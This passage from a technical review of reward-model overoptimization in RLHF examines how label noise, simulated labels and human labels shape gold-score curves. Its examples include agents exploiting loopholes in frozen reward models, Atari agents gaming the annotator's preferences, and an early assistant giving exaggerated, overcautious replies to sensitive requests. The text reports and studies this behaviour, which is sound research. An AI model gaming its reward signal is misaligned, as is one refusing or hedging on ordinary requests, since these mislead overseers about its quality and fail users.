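*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used the responses and gold scores from Coste and colleagues' experiment to train 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs, with 0% or 25% of the labels flipped and four random seeds per condition. Without flips, overoptimization occurred in some runs at 10,000 and 20,000 pairs. It was more pronounced with flips and more apparent with fewer pairs, as we would expect if flipping labels acts like removing data.

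The shapes of the curves fit the fourfold rule less well. By that rule, 80,000 pairs with 25% flips should be equivalent to 20,000 pairs without flips. The paper shows the usual rise and fall in gold score for the unflipped condition, but with flips the score falls or stays flat and then suddenly rises at large *n*. The paper calls this "reward grokking" and doesn't explain it. A few strongly overrated responses could produce a similar shape, as in the example where the proxy overrated 1% of responses. The late rise also appeared with flips at 20,000 pairs. Since individual seeds can give such different curves, this is only weak evidence that noise does more than reduce the effective amount of data.

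In other runs, the gold score began falling with the first extra draw. Independent errors can't explain this, so these proxies must have systematically given higher scores to worse responses.

### Flips under reinforcement learning

Flipping labels also lowered the gold score in two other experiments with PPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of 1.1-billion-parameter proxies, and the gold reward fell for every algorithm it tested.

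*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compared 3-billion-parameter proxies trained with no added noise and with 30% of the labels flipped. The gold score kept improving during training with the unflipped proxy but declined in the later stages with the flipped one. The policy trained with the flipped proxy also moved further from its starting point in KL divergence, so part of the decline may come from the greater distance and not only from a worse proxy at each distance. Plotting gold score against KL divergence instead of training steps would separate these two effects.

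This experiment is also a less direct test of synthetic labels, because the paper uses an OpenAssistant reward model to score the policy's responses but does not say that this model produced the training labels. If those labels came from people, the proxy would have differed from the gold model even without flipped labels.

### Different noise at the same error rate

Uniform flips and Bradley–Terry sampling tend to mislabel different pairs, so they could have different effects even at the same error rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, using an 11-billion-parameter gold model and a 770-million-parameter policy on summarization and dialogue. They used three kinds of noisy labels: uniform flips, Bradley–Terry samples, and argmax labels from gold scores with added Gaussian noise. They varied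 each kind's error rate from 5% to 50%, trained the policy with DPO, and used the gold model to compare its responses with the initial policy's.

The three kinds of noise gave similar win rates at equal error rates. Raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20–30 points when the error rate was above 40%. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong.

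Two of the three noise types are almost the same, because the logistic noise behind Bradley–Terry sampling is close to normal noise. At error rates of 5–40%, the standard deviation of the normal noise was 1.6–1.8 times the temperature, close to the usual factor of 1.7 for approximating one distribution with the other. The experiment therefore effectively compares uniform flips with one kind of margin-dependent noise.

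The results are also for DPO, which has no separate proxy, and they give a single win rate for each trained policy instead of a curve. They show that the error rate matters more than the type of noise at that level of optimization. Uniform flips could do more harm under stronger optimization, because they sometimes train the proxy to score a very bad response above a good one, which sampling rarely does.

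### A limit that label noise does not change

Aouad and colleagues ask how the best possible gain depends on *M*, the number of comparisons, and *K*, the KL divergence the policy is allowed. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed gold score with standard deviation σ, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability *p*. They prove that the gain over the initial policy, *G*, satisfies

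$$G \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound is the same for argmax and Bradley–Terry labels because it would hold even if the labels were perfect. It combines two limits:

- **Distance from the initial policy.** The initial policy chooses responses without information about their gold scores, so those scores are normally distributed. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by *G* takes a KL divergence of at least *G*²/2σ², which limits the gain to σ√(2*K*). Knowing every gold score exactly would not help.
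- **Number of comparisons.** *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are possible answers to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response. Even with the exact gold scores of those 2*pM* responses, the policy could do no better than pick the best one, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)).

For example, best-of-8,192 sampling has a KL divergence of about 8 nats, so the first limit is 4.0σ. The best of 8,192 normal draws averages about 3.8σ, so this limit is fairly tight when the proxy is perfect.

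Noise enters when we ask how much of this gain a policy can actually achieve. Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2*M*) responses. Argmax labels give the complete ranking. With sampled labels, they rank the responses by the share of comparisons each one wins, so the ranking contains some mistakes. In both cases, if there are enough comparisons, some policy achieves a gain of at least

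$$G \ge c\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

For argmax labels, *c* is a fixed constant. For sampled labels, it depends on *T*/σ, the temperature relative to the spread of the gold scores. As *M* grows with *T*/σ fixed, the ranking mistakes reduce the gain less and less, and in the limit the guaranteed gain is the same for both kinds of labels.

The guarantee for sampled labels is very loose at realistic dataset sizes. With *T* = σ and 300,000 comparisons, the proof shows only that the loss from ranking mistakes is less than about 32,000 standard deviations. Lowering this bound below one standard deviation would take more than 10<sup>70</sup> comparisons. The actual loss is surely far smaller, but measuring it takes an experiment.

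The theory also explains little about the falling part of the curve. Its ideal proxy gives each response its expected gold score given the labels, so allowing more KL divergence never lowers the policy's expected gold score. The gain levels off when the comparisons provide no further information, whereas further optimization against an ordinary trained proxy can lower the gold score.

### Argmax and sampled labels on the same pairs

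Few experiments change only the labelling rule and track the gold score during optimization. Aouad and colleagues made the most direct comparison of argmax and sampled labels. For each proxy size they tested with noise, they used the same initial parameters, pairs, training order and test responses for both kinds of labels.

The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. Sampling at *T* = 1 reversed about a third of the labels. The researchers evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-*n* and a method called tilting, which weights responses by the exponential of their proxy scores to approximate ideal KL-penalized reinforcement learning. For each proxy they recorded the peak gain in gold score and fitted the line

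$$\text{peak gain} = a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

The table gives the share of the variation in peak gain that this line explains (R²).

| Proxy | Optimization method | Argmax labels | Sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Best-of-*n* | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 0.6B | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Best-of-*n* | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 1.7B | Tilting | 0.989 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Best-of-*n* | 0.972 | not tested |
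| 4B | Tilting | 0.970 | not tested |

The peak gain grows in roughly the same way under both labelling rules, although the fit is slightly worse with sampled labels. The exact form of the growth is less certain, because with sampled labels and the 0.6B proxy, a line in log *M* fits slightly better than one in √log *M*, but the difference is not statistically significant. Growth proportional to *M* or √*M* fits much worse in every condition.

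These figures measure the shape of the relationship, not how much noise lowers the peaks. Two sets of peaks could fit a line equally well even if one set were half as high. But the peak grows slowly with the number of comparisons, which suggests why noise might lower it less than the error rate implies. If uniform flips made a third of the labels wrong, the earlier rule would make 300,000 comparisons equivalent to about 32,000. Because the peak depends on √log *M*, this would undo only about a third of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The same ninefold loss of data would lower the peak more at the small end of the range, which would bend the fitted line and might explain part of the looser fit. These labels were sampled, not flipped uniformly, so the real loss is probably different.

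### Which parts of the curve depend on the labels

The height of the gold curve clearly depends on the labels. Flips lowered the gold score in the experiments with separate proxies, and both flips and sampling lowered win rates in DPO. The position of the peak probably depends on the labels too. With flips, declines that were otherwise hard to see became visible within 12,500 draws, and even noise that affects only the slope would make an existing peak occur earlier.

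The gold score can fall even without label noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw it rise and then fall using argmax labels, which always agree with the gold model. A small experiment with clean labels may therefore miss overoptimization because it stops too early, and flipping some labels can make the decline start early enough to observe.

The peak seems to grow similarly with more data under argmax and sampled labels, at least for one gold model and one draw of the noisy labels. It is unclear whether sampling and uniform flips at the same error rate would give different curves under strong optimization. The DPO results suggest little difference under milder optimization. Testing this with separate proxies would require several seeds per labelling rule, because even proxies trained on identical labels can differ in whether they overoptimize.

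## Simulated labels compared with human labels

None of the experiments with gold models shows whether human labels would give similar curves. Testing this requires training proxies on both kinds of label for the same task. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of this kind in *AlpacaFarm*. Their simulated labels come from language models that read an instruction and two responses and choose the better one, rather than from a scalar gold score, so the labels have no margins and may not be transitive.

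### People, a noisy pool and a single GPT-4 prompt

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open language model, on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. They then compared three kinds of annotator:

- **People.** From 34 crowdworkers, the researchers chose the 16 who agreed with their own labels more than 70% of the time. Labelling the pairs cost about $3,000.
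- **A noisy pool.** Thirteen simulated annotators used GPT-4, ChatGPT or an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, with different prompts and examples. One had instructions to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. The researchers also flipped 25% of the pool's labels.
- **One GPT-4 annotator.** It used a single prompt and always gave the model's most likely answer.

For each kind of label, they trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model and optimized against it with PPO, best-of-*n* and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-*n* responses. They then measured how often the resulting responses beat Davinci003's on 805 test instructions. People judged the policies trained on human labels, GPT-4 judged those trained on GPT-4's labels, and the pool without label flips judged those trained on the noisy pool's labels.

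With human labels and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-*n* did best at around 16 draws. With the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rate did not decline, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, the reverse of the result with human labels.

It is unclear how much best-of-*n* declines with human labels. One table in the paper lists a human win rate of 50.7% for best-of-1,024, and another lists a win rate of 51% for best-of-16. These may be the same run under two names.

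Dubois and colleagues then used best-of-*n* to test the sources of variability separately. The win rate kept rising with the pool alone, seemed to fall eventually with GPT-4 plus flips, and fell most clearly with the pool plus flips. They also tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization. Their explanation is that a single simulated annotator varies so little that it is "very easy" for a proxy to emulate, whereas the variability of human labels degrades the proxy.

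The 25% flip rate was chosen because it reproduced the effect, so the resemblance between the noisy pool's curve and the human curve is not a successful prediction. The experiment shows that adding flips, with everything else unchanged, can turn a rising curve into one that falls, but the human curve may fall for a different reason.

### How noisy the human labels were

Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others for the same pair, all from the same kind of annotator. They call this rate the variance. It was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool, 0.26 for the pool without flips and 0.1 for GPT-4. GPT-4's rate is above zero probably because the researchers shuffled the order of the responses and had it label several pairs at once.

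These figures are not flip rates, because the majority of three labels can also be wrong. Suppose each kind of annotator has a usual answer for every pair and departs from it at a constant rate *e*. The majority of three labels matches the usual answer with probability *m*, and the measured variance is *v*:

$$m = (1-e)^3 + 3e(1-e)^2, \qquad v = e\,m + (1-e)(1-m)$$

The values in the table come from solving this for *e* and applying the earlier rule that random flips multiply a dataset's value by (1 − 2*e*)².

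| Annotator | Variance | Implied error rate | 10,000 labels are worth | Overoptimization seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | 6,900 | No |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 20% | 3,600 | No |
| People | 0.35 | 27% | 2,200 | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | 900 | Yes |

The model is crude, since people surely disagree more on some pairs than on others, but we can check it. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels raises the error rate from 20% to 35%. At that rate the formula predicts a variance of 0.43, which matches the value Dubois and colleagues measured.

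The noisy pool is therefore noisier than the people it imitates. Under this model, a flip rate of about 12% would have matched the human variance. At 17.5%, the pool's variance would have been about 0.39, yet Dubois and colleagues saw no overoptimization at that rate. This comparison assumes that they varied the flips on the pool, which seems likely. Random noise at the human level may therefore not be enough to explain the human curve, though the evidence is thin because a small decline at 17.5% would have been easy to miss. People may also have preferences that a 7-billion-parameter proxy can't represent, or share biases that it exaggerates.

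A single person matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. The simulated pool without label flips matched that majority 65% of the time, and the best GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. A GPT-4 annotator therefore agrees with people about as often as a typical crowdworker does, but it is far more consistent with itself. Agreement with people doesn't measure that consistency, so an experimenter who wants realistic labels needs to measure both.

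The human figure also depends on who did the labelling. The researchers chose crowdworkers who agreed with them, which probably made the labels more consistent than those of an unselected group. They also removed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. But about 18% of the labels marked a response as only "slightly" better, and the researchers treated these the same as clear preferences, which probably added noise.

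### Why clean labels overoptimized in one experiment but not the other

Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw clear overoptimization with argmax labels, which contain no noise. If consistent labels are so easy to imitate, it is unclear why the curves in their study fell when the GPT-4 curves didn't.

| | Gao and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | 6B reward model | GPT-4 with one prompt |
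| Proxy size | 3M to 3B | 7B |
| Training comparisons | 90,000 in the main runs | 10,000 |
| Largest *n* | 60,000 (10 nats) | 1,024 (5.9 nats) |
| Measure of quality | Average gold score | Win rate on 805 instructions |

Proxy size is probably part of the answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β, the coefficient that pulls the gold score down, shrank steadily as the proxy grew, and even their largest proxy had less than half as many parameters as the one in AlpacaFarm. They also had nine times as many comparisons, but the extra data should have made overoptimization harder to see. Policy size probably doesn't matter much, because their policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

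The range of *n* could explain a lot. The earlier example of a best-of-*n* curve, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, peaks at about 147 draws. It has lost only 5% of its peak gain by 1,024 draws, but 34% by 60,000. If the peak gain were 15 points of win rate, those losses would be less than 1 point and about 5 points. With 805 test instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so Dubois and colleagues could not have detected the smaller loss.

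This doesn't explain why PPO also showed no decline with GPT-4 labels. The KL penalty may have helped. Dubois and colleagues used a small one in their PPO runs, but Gao and colleagues used none in most of theirs. Gao and colleagues also found that adding one had much the same effect as stopping early.

The average gold score and the win rate also respond differently to rare, terrible responses. If optimization turns 5% of a policy's responses into nonsense that scores 10 standard deviations lower, the average gold score falls by half a standard deviation. The win rate falls by at most 5 percentage points, because a terrible response counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. The average score can therefore fall while the win rate is still rising.

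The choice of judge is a less promising explanation, because in both experiments the model that labelled the data also scored the results. GPT-4 was also not too small to stand in for people. A stand-in should be larger than the proxy, because a proxy generally can't represent human preferences, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also assumes. The size gap between GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter proxy is presumably much wider than the gap between a 6-billion-parameter gold model and a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

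The two results don't really contradict each other. With a large proxy and a short range of *n*, noise may determine whether the decline appears within the experiment, as it did for Coste, Anwar and colleagues with much smaller proxies.

### Training on simulated labels and asking people to judge

Dubois and colleagues also asked people to judge policies trained on simulated labels. This is a test that a purely synthetic experiment can't include.

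| Policy | Training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | People | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | People | 51% |
| PPO | One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Initial policy | None | 44% |
| PPO | Noisy pool | 43% |

The noisy pool's labels gave the more realistic curve but the worse policy. PPO raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when measured with the pool's labels, but human evaluators found the policy no better than before. The researchers describe this as a tradeoff between a simulator's faithfulness and the performance of the models trained in it.

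Label noise can't be the only factor, because human labels were much noisier than GPT-4's and still produced the better policy. The likely reason is that crowdworkers' preferences differ somewhat from GPT-4's, and crowdworkers judged the policies. The 5-point difference is only about twice its standard error, though.

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. People can, for instance, choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. In a synthetic experiment the gold score is the goal by definition, so this second source of overoptimization doesn't exist.

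The simulator did much better at ranking methods. Across the models and training methods that Dubois and colleagues compared, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.98, or 0.94 excluding models they didn't train themselves. Some of this success comes from shared preferences for longer responses, which people chose 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, and for responses with lists.

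Settings transferred less well than rankings. The researchers chose a KL penalty of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, partly because the two proxies' scores had different scales. The policies also developed differently, with responses after 80 steps of PPO averaging 624 characters with human labels and 863 with simulated ones. An experimenter could therefore use the simulator to decide which method to try, but not when to stop optimizing.

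### Scripted teachers in games and robotics

Reinforcement learning researchers had compared simulated and human labels years earlier. Their scripted teachers apply the argmax rule to a known numerical reward, such as a game's score, which makes them closer to a gold reward model than AlpacaFarm's annotators are.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare clips one or two seconds long. On simulated robots, human labels were half as efficient as scripted ones at worst and equally efficient at best. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted labels.

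By the rule for random flips, a flip rate of about 11% is equivalent to losing 40% of the data, and a rate of about 15% to losing half. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports mistakes in 5–10% of human labels in later Atari experiments. Ordinary errors could therefore explain much of the difference, though Christiano and colleagues also suspected that contractors were inconsistent with one another and worked at an uneven pace. Each of their human results comes from a single run, so the efficiency figures are rough.

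Human labels did clearly better than simulated labels in two cases. In one, the contractors were told to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. In the other, the driving game Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards passing another car, whereas the score rewards only successful passing, which an untrained agent rarely manages.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels worked better than scripted ones in one of nine games, about as well in most, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized dying, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from losing a ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Adding random mistakes to scripted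 labels at the human error rate hardly affected most games but significantly reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

These comparisons favour the scripted teacher because the reward that generates its labels also measures success. An annotator with a different goal counts as wrong even if most people would share that goal. Simulated labels have the same advantage whenever a gold model both labels the data and scores the final policy.

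*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) showed that the choice of teacher can change which reward model looks best. It compared three designs: a simple network that scores each moment separately, a recurrent network that takes earlier moments into account, and the paper's own transformer, which also learns how much weight to give each moment. The table shows average scores over eight runs.

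| Tasks | Teacher | Simple | Recurrent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze navigation | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Walking and hopping | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

With scripted labels, the transformer has no advantage over the other two designs at walking and hopping, but with human labels it is clearly ahead because the other two do much worse. Scripted labels fit the simple design by construction because they come from adding up a reward for each moment, whereas people respond to the whole clip. In one example, the scripted label favored a robot that was nearer the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human preferred the one still on its feet.

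This is direct evidence that a scripted reward can be easier to represent than human judgement, as well as less noisy. The human teachers were the researchers, who knew the tasks well, so careless mistakes are a less likely explanation than they would be with crowdworkers. Still, the results vary widely between runs on some tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) left out the maze tasks because of a serious bug in the environment's code, so the maze rows deserve less weight.

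Scripted labels didn't always give better results. On one of the hopping datasets, the transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, although the standard deviation between runs was about 30 in both cases. Kim and colleagues warn that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

The early experiments also support Gao and colleagues' finding that overoptimization can occur without label noise. When Christiano and colleagues collected all of their scripted labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

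Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. In three games, the new agents performed much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while lowering the game score. The frozen models had apparently learned from scripted labels, since the researchers picked the best of several seeds and had only one run with human labels. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. When the reward model kept learning, fresh labels could correct a loophole once the agent began to use it. The standard gold-model pipeline doesn't allow this because its dataset is fixed.

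### Overoptimization with human labels throughout

The most rigorous way to avoid simulated labels is to save copies of the policy during training and have people compare them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports such a test of an early Anthropic assistant. Crowdworkers judged that the policy improved a lot during training, but their ratings didn't match the improvement the reward model predicted.

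Since such comparisons are slow and expensive, the researchers also used a cheaper method. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other, which served much like a gold model. They repeated this with reward models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. Both patterns match what Gao and colleagues later found with synthetic labels. However, a growing gap between two scores is weaker evidence than a fall in quality, because the second score can keep rising while it lags behind the first.

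The split also misses some errors. Random labelling mistakes differ between the halves, so the second model can reveal when a policy exploits errors the first model learned from those mistakes. But if annotators in both halves favour long answers, or if neither network can check a fact, both models will overrate the same responses. The researchers acknowledge that such shared failures make the experiments inconclusive. The gap between predicted and actual quality is probably wider than the gap between the two models' scores.

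They also saw clear overoptimization in an earlier version of the assistant, which gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed slight displeasure. This was partly due to how they had collected the harmlessness data. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to a difficult request. Randomly flipping labels wouldn't reproduce this problem, because it comes from which comparisons people made, not from mistakes in making them.

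Human labels also became harder to predict as the policies improved. The reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between responses from the early models, 70% on responses chosen by best-of-*n*, and 67% on responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning. We would expect this, since the best responses tend to be close in quality.

Tests with human labels remained uncommon in later work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used synthetic settings, partly because human evaluation can't provide scores quickly enough during training. The paper adds what it calls a non-synthetic experiment, which uses a 7-billion-parameter reward model with 83% accuracy on held-out labels. It compares saved copies of the policy by win rate instead of using a gold score. But the reward model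 was trained on UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4 rather than human annotators.
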